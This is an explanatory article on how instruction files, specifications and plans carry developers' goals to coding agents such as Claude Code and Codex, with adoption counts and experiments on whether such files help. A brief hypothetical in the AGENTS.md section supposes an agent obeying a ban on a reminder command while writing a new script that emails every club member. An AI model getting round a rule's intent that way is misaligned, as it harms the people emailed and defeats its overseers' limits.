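# How well specifications, plans and instruction files carry users' goals to coding agents

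## What are specifications, plans and instruction files, and why are they written for coding agents?

Specifications, plans and instruction files are text files where software developers write what they want from an AI coding agent. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a repository (the folder that holds a project's files and their recorded history), edit those files and run commands until a software task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. At first, developers steered agents mostly by chatting with them and correcting each step. As tasks have grown longer, many developers have moved their goals from the chat into files that colleagues and later agents can also open.

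### How a coding agent works, and why goals stated in chat disappear

On its own, a language model can only produce text. The software around it is called the harness, which *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes as the part that lets the model interact with its environment through specialised tools, for example to run commands or change files. The harness also loads files for the model to read and prompts the user for permission when an action needs it.

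Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model gathers information, acts, checks the result and starts again. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The user can interrupt at any point, but the agent can also work alone for many hours. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes giving OpenAI's agent an empty repository and asking it to build a design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code.

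During such a run, the model can rely only on its training and its context. The context is the text available to the model while it works: the conversation so far, the files it has opened, the output of its commands and the instructions that the harness adds. When a conversation approaches the context's maximum length, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation may be lost in this step. Instructions in a file at the top level of the project remain available because the harness rereads the file from disk.

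A session is one conversation with its own context, and each new session starts without the history of earlier ones. Claude Code saves a transcript on the user's machine, and the user can resume the old session. The model also writes notes for itself about the user's corrections and preferences, which the harness loads at the start of later sessions. Neither helps a team much. The transcript stays on one person's computer, and it mixes what the user finally wanted with every idea they dropped along the way. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) write in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that when a developer states a goal only in chat, teammates cannot review it and future agents cannot read it.

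### A one-line request

Suppose that the secretary of a tennis club types one line to a coding agent: build a page where members can book courts and cancel their bookings. The request sounds complete, yet it leaves open at least five things:

- how late a member may cancel free of charge;
- how far ahead a member may book;
- how many bookings one member may hold at a time;
- whether a member may book a court to play with a guest from outside the club;
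- what becomes of a booking when rain or repairs close the court.

This request is underspecified, meaning that several different programs would satisfy it but the club wants only some of them. An agent can build a page that runs and looks fine whatever the answers are. If members can cancel for free up to the moment of play, courts may stand empty on Saturday mornings while other members wait for one. If members must give two days' notice, someone who falls ill the night before has to pay. The committee may well have a rule in mind, such as 24 hours' notice because it takes about a day to find another player, but an agent cannot find that rule in an empty repository.

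### Three kinds of file

The club's wishes would end up in different files, depending on what they concern and how long they apply.

| | Instruction file | Specification | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Standing rules for all work in the repository | What one feature or change must do, and when the result counts as correct | How the agent intends to carry out one task |
| Usual author | Developers, sometimes starting from an agent's draft | An agent drafts it; the developer supplies the intent and reviews the text | The agent |
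| Lifespan | As long as the project, with edits | Varies: developers update it, archive it or discard it | Usually one task |
| Tennis club example | "Run the booking tests before you finish any change." | "A member may cancel free of charge until 24 hours before the start." | "Add a cancellation time to the bookings table, then write the fee check, then the button." |

The most widely supported instruction file is AGENTS.md, a plain text file with no required fields. Its website describes it as a README for agents, after the README file that introduces a project to human readers. Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, and can read either file. The most useful content is whatever a competent newcomer would get wrong. Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, gives the example of Kubo, a project in the programming language Go. An experienced Go developer would build it with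 `go build`, but Kubo needs `make build`, which adds settings that the program requires, so its maintainers put that command in the file. Anthropic advises adding a rule when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when developers find themselves retyping a correction from the last session.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined instruction files across popular, active projects. The median project has 818 words of instructions. On average, a little over half of the statements are rules, and the rest describe the project or give references such as commands. Developers had edited 81.8% of the instruction sets after creating them, which fits the idea of a standing document. Upkeep is uneven, though. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which used a different sample of 1,000 repositories,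 found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files analysed.

The cancellation deadline belongs in a specification, or spec, rather than in an instruction file. An instruction file applies to every task, so the deadline would take up room in the context even when the agent was working on the club's newsletter. The spec would also contain acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished software must meet for the user to accept it. One criterion might be that, for a court booked for Saturday at 10:00, cancelling on Friday at 9:59 is free and cancelling on Friday at 10:01 costs the court fee. This leaves the agent much less to guess than "members can cancel".

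Spec-driven development means writing a spec before the code and having the agent work from it. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, found that the definition was still changing. Most of the toolmakers Agarwal and colleagues interviewed want a spec to describe what the software should do and leave how it should do it to other documents. But when the researchers had a language model judge 1,000 documents from active repositories, 77.6% of the specs contained implementation detail, often including the names of classes and files.

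Practitioners also disagree about how long to keep a spec up to date. Some keep a living spec, updating it to match the current intended behaviour. Others keep a change record, writing a new spec for each change and leaving the old ones as history, and a few throw the spec away once the code exists. In the 266 repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied most closely, 81.5% of spec files had only one recorded commit (a saved change in the project's history). This may not mean the specs were neglected, because the two most widely used tools open a new spec for each change, and a spec kept as history doesn't need updating.

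A plan covers one task. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model searches and reads but doesn't edit source files, then presents a plan for the user to approve. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) makes the plan a file that the agent updates as it works. The plan's author must write for a complete beginner who has only the repository and the plan. The agent must record its progress at every stopping point and log each decision with its reason, so that a new session could resume the work from the plan alone.

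Few projects publish plans of this kind. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) screened 36,710 GitHub projects and found 85 plan files in 10 repositories, one of which held 77.6% of the files. Most appeared in a single commit, as expected for a document that is no longer needed when the task ends. The study covered only folders that belong to particular tools, so it would have missed plans that developers saved elsewhere.

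These files overlap in practice. In the 25-hour run, Choi's spec set the goals, the constraints and the meaning of "done", and a separate plan split the work into milestones. But the plan also had acceptance criteria for every milestone, and OpenAI's planning template calls its plans "executable specifications". To tell whether a line is specification or plan, it is more reliable to ask who would mind if it changed than to go by the file's name. Changing 24 hours to 12 gives the club a different cancellation policy, but members don't need to know if the agent stores bookings in two database tables instead of the one it had planned.

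### Written goals and trained preferences

A model also has preferences from its training, for example about how many comments to put in code or when to stop and ask. These preferences are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. A user cannot read or edit a preference in the weights, but the club's committee can open a spec, find the line about cancellation and change 24 to 12.

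The same model also serves many users who want incompatible things. Zarzycki found that among instruction files with rules on commit messages (the short notes that accompany saved changes), 7.4% prohibit crediting the AI and 3.5% require it. No single trained habit would suit both groups, but each project can state its preference in its instruction file. These files can also make up for outdated training. For example, the development server of Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, adds a warning to some projects' instruction files that Next.js's programming interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data.

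The model's training still affects what the agent does, however. An instruction file reaches the model as text, alongside the task, the code and the output of commands, and Sharma (2026) points out in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* that nothing in the agent checks whether it followed the rules. The model also relies on its training to fill gaps in a spec. If the club's spec omits the cancellation deadline, the agent will still build a page, and its training will determine whether that page has a deadline and what the deadline is.

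### Adoption

Sharma counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories on 27 November 2026, up from about 20,000 in August 2025. Of these, 719,000 were at the top level, one per repository. Zarzycki's October census of 22,854 popular and active repositories found a top-level AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of them. Agarwal and colleagues found 503,767 spec files in 85,300 public repositories in July 2026, although one automated account had generated 13,749 of those repositories.

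### Can a file replace the conversation, and how does it go wrong?

Developers who write their goals down this way use the file to convey what they used to explain in conversation. It is an open question whether a file can replace asking the user. OpenAI's guidance includes both approaches. Under its planning template, an agent implementing a plan should resolve ambiguities itself and not prompt the user for next steps. In Codex's plan mode, which comes before any code, the agent asks the user follow-up questions when it needs clarification. For the tennis club, an agent following the template would pick a cancellation deadline and log its reasons, while an agent in plan mode would ask the secretary what the deadline is.

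The spec, the code and the user's wishes can differ in three ways. In implementation drift, the agent may write code that charges members from 12 hours before play, although the spec correctly has 24. In spec decay, the committee may shorten the notice period to 12 hours and have a volunteer change the code without updating the spec. The next agent to read the old spec may then wrongly change the page back to 24 hours. The spec may also have been wrong from the start, because the secretary didn't think about guests until a member brought one.

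## How does an instruction file such as AGENTS.md reach and steer an agent?

An instruction file can affect an agent's work only after the harness finds it and copies its text into the context. Suppose the tennis club keeps this AGENTS.md at the top level of its repository. The arrows, which are not part of the file, mark lines that carry a goal.

```
# Tennis club website

Members book courts here. Many are over 70 and use a phone.        <- goal
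Booking code is in bookings/, newsletter code in newsletter/.
Start the site with `npm run dev`.
Run the booking tests before you finish any change.
Keep every page readable on a small phone without zooming.         <- goal
Never show one member's phone number to another member.            <- goal
Ask before adding a paid service: the club has no money for one.   <- goal
Never run `npm run send-reminders`: it emails real members.        <- goal
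```

The unmarked lines are a map of the code, a command and a routine check. The last line also names a command, but the goal is in the reason after the colon. Without that reason, an agent could obey the rule and still write a new script that emails everyone in the club.

### Where the harness looks

Codex and Claude Code both search for instruction files from the working directory, the folder where the user starts the agent. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex first reads a file in the user's home folder that applies to all of that user's projects. It then goes from the top of the repository down to the working directory, reading at most one file from each folder, and joins the texts in the order it read them.

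Claude Code also orders its instruction files from general to specific. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four levels: a file that an organisation installs on all its machines, a developer's personal file for all projects, a project's shared file, and the developer's personal file for that project, which stays out of the shared repository.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
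| Shared project file | AGENTS.md | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md |
| Personal file | `~/.codex/AGENTS.md` | `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` for all projects, CLAUDE.local.md for one |
| Folders above the working directory | Searches from the top of the repository | Searches every folder above |
| Folders below the working directory | Does not search them | Loads a folder's file when the model opens or edits something there |
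| Size limit at the start | 32 KiB in total, which users can raise | Skips any single file over 4 MiB |

The row on folders below the working directory matters most in large repositories. If the club has a second instruction file in `bookings/` and a volunteer starts Codex at the top level, Codex doesn't load that file, even for a change to the booking code. The volunteer would have to start Codex inside `bookings/` for it to load the file. Claude Code would load the file as soon as the model opened any booking code.

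Codex limits instructions to 32 KiB, roughly 5,000 English words, and the blog KernelTalks warns that it silently drops anything beyond that. Few projects come close to the limit. Zarzycki found that only one in ten has more than 3,010 words of top-level instructions.

By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above. A personal CLAUDE.local.md also counts in this check. If a volunteer creates one to record a private preference, Claude Code stops reading the club's AGENTS.md on that computer unless they change a setting to load both.

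Both harnesses load these files at the start of a session. Claude Code delivers the text as a user message after the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the harness puts at the beginning of the context. The model therefore receives the club's rules in much the same way as a typed request.

### Which instruction wins

The harness itself resolves conflicts between instructions in only a few cases. In Codex, for example, a developer can put an AGENTS.override.md in the same folder as an AGENTS.md. Codex then ignores the AGENTS.md, so its text never reaches the model.

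In most other cases both instructions reach the model, which has to choose between them. The documentation company Mintlify gives the usual rule for AGENTS.md: the file closest to the code takes precedence, and the user's chat messages override every file. OpenAI also says that closer files override earlier guidance, because they appear later in the combined text.

Anthropic warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. An earlier version of its documentation gave project rules priority over personal rules because project rules load later, but the current version says the model may follow either. A rule's position in the context at best influences which one the model follows, so a team that needs a particular rule followed should delete any that contradict it.

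### What happens in a long session

When Claude Code compacts a long conversation, it restores the top-level CLAUDE.md but not the CLAUDE.md files in subfolders. Those files entered the conversation when the model opened something in their folder, so the harness summarises them with the rest of the conversation. It reloads a subfolder's file only when the model next works on a file there, and until then the agent may be working without that file's rules. Anthropic advises developers to move any rule that must survive compaction into the top-level file.

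Specs and plans have weaker protection. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the most recently modified files that the model has read or edited, up to five. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the model gets only its location. A long spec that nobody has changed since the morning could easily drop out of the context, although the agent can open it again.

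Codex builds its chain of instructions once per session. If the club's committee changes a rule while the agent is working, the user has to restart Codex to load the new version. OpenAI's guide does not cover how compaction affects the chain.

### Instructions and enforced rules

Loading a file doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Permission settings and hooks don't depend on the model's decision. With a permission setting, the harness checks each command the model proposes and blocks forbidden ones. A hook is a command that developers write and the harness runs at a fixed point, such as after every edit.

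Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, measured how many written security rules correspond to a control that can enforce them. Yan searched 481 public CLAUDE.md files for phrases such as "never" and "do not", and a language model classified 870 of the passages as security rules. About 4–16% of these rules matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how exact the match had to be. For example, a permission setting can block the command `npm publish`, but no built-in control can detect whether a log contains a customer's secrets.

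The study is limited to files from the top of GitHub's search results, and its search phrases missed about a third of the security rules in a sample that a reviewer read in full. Yan also left out hooks because they require extra code, so a team that writes hooks could enforce more than 16%. Even so, a developer who writes "never" in one of these files gets no indication of whether anything will enforce it.

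The club could have the harness block `npm run send-reminders`, but that would not stop a new script that sends the same emails. To prevent that, the club still relies on the model to understand the reason for the rule.

Some evidence suggests that instruction files steer agents. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at two projects that had added a rule to indent code by four spaces. The share of AI-written lines that broke the rule fell from 60.8% before the rule to 11.0% afterwards in a project using Claude Code, and from 20.2% to 7.6% in one using GitHub Copilot. Results from two projects can't show that the rule caused these drops, since a newer model might have had the same effect. Because some violations remained, a rule this mechanical is better left to a hook that reformats the code after each edit.

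### From vendor files to a common format

At first, each vendor had its own instruction file. Claude Code read CLAUDE.md, Copilot read `.github/copilot-instructions.md` and Google's Gemini tools read GEMINI.md, so a team using different agents had to maintain several copies of the same rules. AGENTS.md appeared as a common format in August 2025, and Codex was among the first tools to adopt it. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced support on 28 August, and Copilot continued to read the older files.

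The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now oversees AGENTS.md. Anthropic co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation, but Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md directly until 18 September 2026.

Most projects that adopt instruction files no longer start with CLAUDE.md. Among the popular projects in Zarzycki's census, 73.7% of those that adopted instruction files between January and August 2025 started with CLAUDE.md, compared with 17.1% of those that did so from May 2026 onwards. Of the 2,388 projects that have both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, 1,540 use CLAUDE.md only to point to AGENTS.md, and 598 maintain two files with different content.

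### What developers write in them

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories where developers already used coding agents. They labeled a sample of 332 files by hand, using 16 types of content. Zarzycki later used a language model to apply the same labels to 6,578 files from more popular projects, and corrected for the model's tendency to assign too many. The table gives the share of files that contain each type of content.

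| Type of content | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Zarzycki (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | 67% (51–75) |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% | 69% (54–80) |
| Architecture | 68.1% | 70% (63–75) |
| Development process | 65.1% | 91% (82–100) |
| Build and run commands | 63.0% | 49% (27–61) |
| System overview | 59.0% | 48% (37–56) |
| The agent's role and behaviour | 24.1% | 71% (59–92) |
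| Security | 14.8% | 28% (22–33) |
| Performance | 14.5% | 15% (8–21) |
| User interface and experience | 8.7% | 20% (14–32) |

The two samples differ in more than date, so the table can't show whether habits have changed. In both, most files cover how to test and structure the code. Few discuss what the software is like to use, so the club's line about small phones would be unusual.

Neither study reports how much of the text states a goal, but Zarzycki's count of individual statements allows a rough estimate. In the average project, a little over half of the statements are rules, which express some preference. Most of the rest describe the project (29.8% of statements) or list commands and links (17.6%). Rules and descriptions can be hard to tell apart. Zarzycki sorted 60 statements by hand, and the models' labels matched the hand labels in 82–83% of the cases where neither had used "reference".

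Even the rules are mostly about how to write and check code, and 74.0% of instructions come without a reason. An agent that reads "run the booking tests" isn't told which failure the developer wants to prevent. If the tests don't cover the case at hand, the agent can't tell from the rule what else to check.

### How the files grow

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had changed 67.0% of CLAUDE.md files in more than one commit, and about 60% of AGENTS.md and Copilot files. The median gap between edits was one to three days, which suggests that developers add rules as problems come up. In a sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions and 32 reworded existing ones, but no more than 19 removed any.

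Instruction files grow because instructions are so rarely removed. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in the average file more than tripled over the file's life. Two thirds of the instructions that were removed went in commits that cleared at least three quarters of the file, and the file usually started growing again afterward.

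Chakrabarti proposes that maintainers keep old rules because they forget why they added them and don't dare to delete them. The files' histories fit this explanation, since the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to remove it individually. Chakrabarti tested the idea by having language models maintain sets of instructions over 51 rounds, learning only from feedback on which hidden requirements the output had failed. Without comments, the sets grew to about three times the length of a reference set. When the models could use comments to record why they had added each instruction, the sets ended only 1.4% longer than the reference and met just as many requirements. The experiment used artificial writing tasks, so human maintainers may behave differently.

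Developers can explain a rule to each other in CLAUDE.md without using up context by putting the reason in an HTML comment, a kind of hidden note that Claude Code removes before it loads the text. If the club finds a sponsor, the treasurer can see from the words "the club has no money for one" that the rule on paid services may no longer apply.

### Generated files and agents' own notes

Many developers start their instruction file from a generated draft. In Claude Code, the command `/init` has the model study the repository and draft a CLAUDE.md with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it discovers. Codex has a command of the same name, which *Bootstrapping AGENTS.md* (2026) recommends for a first draft. Zarzycki found traces of these commands in 15.8% of projects with instruction files. Developers had later edited 82.4% of those files, about the same share as for other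 instruction files.

A draft of this kind can contain only what the model can find in the repository. The model can find `npm run dev` in the club's code, but it can't learn from the code that many members are over 70. Anthropic tells users to add what the model wouldn't find by itself. Its `/doctor` command proposes cutting folder layouts and other content that the model could work out from the code, while keeping pitfalls and reasons.

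Claude Code has a feature called auto memory, in which the model writes notes for itself. The notes cover the user's corrections and preferences, decisions about the project, and where to find outside information. The harness loads only an index of them, up to 200 lines or 25 KB, and the model opens the longer notes when it needs them. Users can read, edit and delete all of them.

The notes Claude Code saves for itself stay on one machine. If a volunteer tells it to remember that the club never emails members on Sundays, it saves the rule to these notes by default, and other volunteers' agents don't receive it. To share the rule, the volunteer has to ask Claude Code to add it to CLAUDE.md.

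Agents edit the shared files as well. One project in Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' sample instructs agents to update its AGENTS.md whenever they learn something that future tasks might need. In 36.4% of the projects Zarzycki examined, at least one later edit to the instructions carried an AI tool's signature. Such edits appear in the project's history, unlike private notes, so a colleague can check whether the team wants the agent's new rule.

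## Do instruction files make agents' work better?

Researchers usually judge a coding agent by whether its code passes tests that the agent cannot see. By this measure, two experiments published in 2026 found no reliable benefit from the instruction files that projects actually use. A third found that an agent finished small tasks sooner with a file, but did not test whether the code was correct. The files changed how agents worked, including which commands they ran and how much they tested. It is less clear whether the files brought the code closer to what developers wanted, because hidden tests seldom check that.

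In these experiments, researchers pick a change that developers have already made to a real project, return the repository to its state before the change, and ask the agent to make it. To measure the effect of an instruction file, they run the same task with and without it.

### Success rates with and without a file

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the largest of the three experiments. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of reported problems in 11 popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file, so each agent generated one using its harness's recommended command. To study developer-written files, the researchers also built a collection of 138 tasks from 12 less popular Python repositories.

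Four agents attempted every task once in each condition. On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percentage points. The table shows the success rates on the 138 new tasks.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
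| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

With developers' files, agents succeeded in 13 more of 552 attempts than with no file, a gain of 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21). If the files had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear in about one experiment in five. Qwen Code, the weakest agent, solved 11 more tasks with the developers' file, while Claude Code solved four fewer. Losses as large as those from generated files would arise by chance even more often (p = 0.87 on SWE-bench Lite and 0.37 on the new tasks).

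The paper's introduction also reports that developers' files outperform generated ones by 7%. That is the relative difference between average success rates of 62.0% and 57.8%, which are 4.2 percentage points apart. This is the only significant difference in success rates between the conditions (p = 0.038), and nearly half of it comes from generated files doing worse than no file. It is a reason to prefer developers' files to generated ones, but it doesn't show that having a file is better than having none.

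The revised paper by Gloaguen and colleagues no longer claims that instruction files reduce task success, but many reports of the experiment describe it as finding that the files do harm. These reports follow the paper's first version, in which Gloaguen and colleagues wrote that the files "tend to reduce task success rates". For example, Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, cite the experiment for a drop of about 3% with generated files.

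The rise in cost is much clearer. Generated files made the average task 20% more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more expensive on the new tasks. Developers' files raised the cost per task by 19% on average and by 42% for GPT-5.2, from $0.38 to $0.54.

Agents spent more because they followed the files' instructions. They ran more tests, searched more of the repository and read more files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. Removing the testing instructions from generated files cut GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in its success rate.

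Descriptions of the repository were less useful. Agents given an overview of the code did not reach the files they needed to change any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeat a project's existing documentation, so they deleted the documentation and ran three of the agents again. Generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average, which suggests they may help projects that have no documentation.

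### Faster work on small changes

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured speed instead of success. They ran Codex on 124 tasks from 10 repositories, once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without. Each task came from a proposed change (a pull request) that the project's developers had reviewed and accepted. The changes were small, with at most 100 lines across five files.

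With the file, median runtime fell by 28.64%, from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds, and the median number of output tokens fell by 16.58%, from 2,925 to 2,440. Both reductions were statistically significant. The model read far more text than it wrote, and the median amount it read hardly changed.

Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 of the results to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt, which rules out empty or random edits but not wrong ones. An agent that finishes sooner because it checks less would also look efficient on these measures.

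The speed gain is also hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Lulla and colleagues saw less output from a coding version of GPT-5.2, but Gloaguen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 in the same harness wrote 20% more reasoning text with developers' files. The smaller tasks or the choice of files may explain the difference. Lulla and colleagues kept only repositories whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and the project's purpose. They suggest that such a file reduces the agent's need to explore, but Gloaguen and colleagues looked for that effect and did not find it.

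### The same tasks, repeated with two agents

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that instruction files had no measurable effect on correctness across 288 evaluated runs. Khatri tested Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three Python repositories, 15 for both agents and two more for Codex alone. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times in each of three conditions: with no instructions, with the full AGENTS.md, and with a set of files on separate topics that it could open when needed.

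| Agent | No instructions | Full AGENTS.md | Topic files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Codex didn't get faster either. Its running time and output stayed within about 4% across the three conditions, so the reduction Lulla and colleagues found did not recur with a later model and different tasks.

An experiment of this size could easily miss a useful effect. Khatri's simulation found that even if instructions changed the success rate by 30 percentage points, an experiment with 17 tasks would detect the change only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the same tasks helps much less than adding new ones, because most tasks either passed every time or failed every time, whatever the agent had read. On the four tasks chosen because Codex sometimes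 solved them, it succeeded in 7 of 12 runs without instructions and 5 of 12 with AGENTS.md.

Khatri estimates that any effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but warns that the sample is too small to treat these as firm limits. The experiment can't rule out a five-point improvement, which a team would probably welcome.

The agent did work differently in one repository, a compiler called opshin. Its AGENTS.md includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per task, down from 3.67 without it, and ran selected tests instead. Average time per task fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds.

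This effect is plausible because the warning gives the agent a fact and an obvious way to act on it, but the evidence is thin. Khatri noticed the pattern while exploring the results, it held in three of the four tasks compared (p = 0.25), and Codex showed no similar time saving.

### Missing facts or missing skill?

In the two experiments that tested correctness, agents could follow an instruction file and still solve only about as many tasks as they did without one. To find out why, Khatri examined four failures in which the agent's code came within a few tests of passing. In one, a cloud toolkit had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent's code renewed it only after a request had failed. In another, the agent built a whole compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill in design and implementation, and that no fact in an AGENTS.md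 file would have prevented the failures.

A follow-up test supports this for the files in their existing form. Khatri reran two of the four tasks under all three conditions, and AGENTS.md did not turn either task from a failure into a success. Claude Code solved the login task in two of three attempts without instructions and in one of three with the file.

But four failures is a small sample, and the line between skill and knowledge is not always clear. Somebody could have written down "Renew the token before it expires", for example. That instruction would belong in a specification for that one change, and a standing instruction file for the whole project would be unlikely to include it.

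Weaker models may benefit more from facts about the repository. Shepard and Albrecht tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 500 tasks, with its context limited to about 16,000 tokens. They had the model create practice bugs for each repository, try to fix them and revise a guidance file wherever the file fell short. Over four trials, the success rate was 25.5% without guidance, 28.3% with an ordinary generated file and 33.0% with the revised one.

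The model solved more tasks because it produced a usable change more often, in 56.2% of tasks instead of 41.7%. About the same share of usable changes were correct in every condition. Many of the newly solved tasks were easy fixes in hard-to-find places, where the fault was in a different module from the feature named in the report. This fits the large gain for Qwen Code in the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, although a more capable agent can often find the right file by searching.

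### What hidden tests leave out

A hidden test is fair only if the task description mentions what it requires. Suppose a benchmark used the tennis club's booking page, and a test required 24 hours' notice for a free cancellation. If the task didn't mention the deadline, an agent that chose 12 hours would fail for guessing differently. A careful benchmark builder would add the deadline to the task or drop the test. Either way, stating the deadline in an instruction file would no longer help the agent pass.

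Gloaguen and colleagues repaired both the task descriptions and the tests in their new collection. Many of the original descriptions were too vague to test, and some were empty. A language model rewrote them using the original text, any linked reports and the finished code. The new descriptions average 212 words and have sections for the expected behaviour and, where needed, a precise specification. The researchers edited the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks to remove requirements that were too specific, such as the exact wording of an error message.

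These repairs make the comparison between agents fairer, but they also leave much less that a file stating the user's goals could add. Lulla and colleagues' tasks have the same limitation, because a language model wrote them from the finished change and included acceptance criteria. Khatri used the developers' own descriptions, which specify less, although developers usually write those once they know what the change does.

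When Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the SWE-bench Lite descriptions in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. No instruction file in their experiment had nearly as large an effect. The model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the solutions, so a user could not expect the same gain from a description written in advance. Still, agents that seemed to lack skill solved many more tasks once they had a fuller description of what the software should do.

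Other preferences are never tested. One instruction in the club's file is to make pages that members can read on a small phone without zooming. If the task is to list this week's bookings, the tests will check that the right bookings appear, so a page in tiny print will pass. An agent that follows the file and enlarges the text scores no higher, and the extra work counts as added cost.

Many real instructions are like this. Zarzycki found rules about code conventions in 74.4% of projects with instruction files and rules about how the agent should go about its work in 67.3%. An agent could break most of these rules and still pass every functional test.

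### Experiments that score the preference itself

More recent experiments check whether the agent did what the developers asked, separately from whether the code works. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave agents tasks with two acceptable designs and wrote hidden tests that accept either, so the pass rate doesn't show which design an agent chose. In four open-source repositories, the existing code returned its data directly, and the researchers wanted new code to put the data inside an outer layer labelled "data". Without instructions, agents did this in none of 120 runs. With a rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, they produced working code in the wanted design in 117 of 120 runs.

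The same researchers compared rules with examples in a repository built for the test, where all the existing code used the unwanted design. Agents used the wanted design in 59 of 60 runs when given a written rule, but in only 38 when given a sample of the wanted code with no statement that it should take priority. The researchers also tried moving the rule from the task description to the instruction file, and agents followed it in 60 of 60 runs in either place.

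These are close to ideal conditions for an instruction file. The rule was short and precise, it applied directly to the task, and in the comparison with examples it was explicitly worded to override the existing code. Real files contain many rules, most of them irrelevant to the task at hand.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of project rules on 121 tasks. In one task, an agent added an option to Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. Its code passed all 171 functional checks, but the agent had not written the changelog entry that Jinja's contributor guide requires.

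He and colleagues built a system that extracts such rules from a repository, checks them against the code and gives them to the agent as files. They then measured how well agents met requirements on tests, documentation, changelogs and style. Compliance rose by 32–45% in relative terms for all three models tested, and the best of them went from 33.8% to 49.2%. Success on functional tests rose by 6–9 percentage points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Generated documentation that described the repository did not consistently improve compliance, which suggests that agents benefit more from an explicit requirement than from a description of the code.

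Even with the rules, the best model passed all the functional tests and all the applicable rule checks on only 10 of the 121 tasks, up from four without them. Agents given the rules also used about a third more tokens.

Design decisions that call for judgement are harder to convey. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, collected 1,787 design constraints from developers' discussions of past changes and linked them to 495 tasks. One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its developers once accepted a simple fix for duplicate search results, then withdrew it because it failed with a common type of database. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro produced the same fix, which passed every test in the benchmark.

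Fewer than half of the solutions that passed the tests met all the design constraints that applied to them. Whether a solution passed the tests was almost unrelated to whether it respected the design. When the researchers gave agents the constraints relevant to each task, the violation rate fell by at most 6.35 percentage points and stayed above 30%. A language model judged these violations, so the exact rates are uncertain. The contrast with the 117 successes out of 120 is still large, probably because an agent can copy a stated format but has to work out what a design constraint means for the code it is working on.

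Some instructions can't be checked from the finished code. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) looks for signs of individual instructions in changes that agents made in real projects, and examines which instructions can be verified this way. The club's rule to ask before adding a paid service is hard to verify, because code without a paid service looks the same whether the agent asked and was told no or never considered one.

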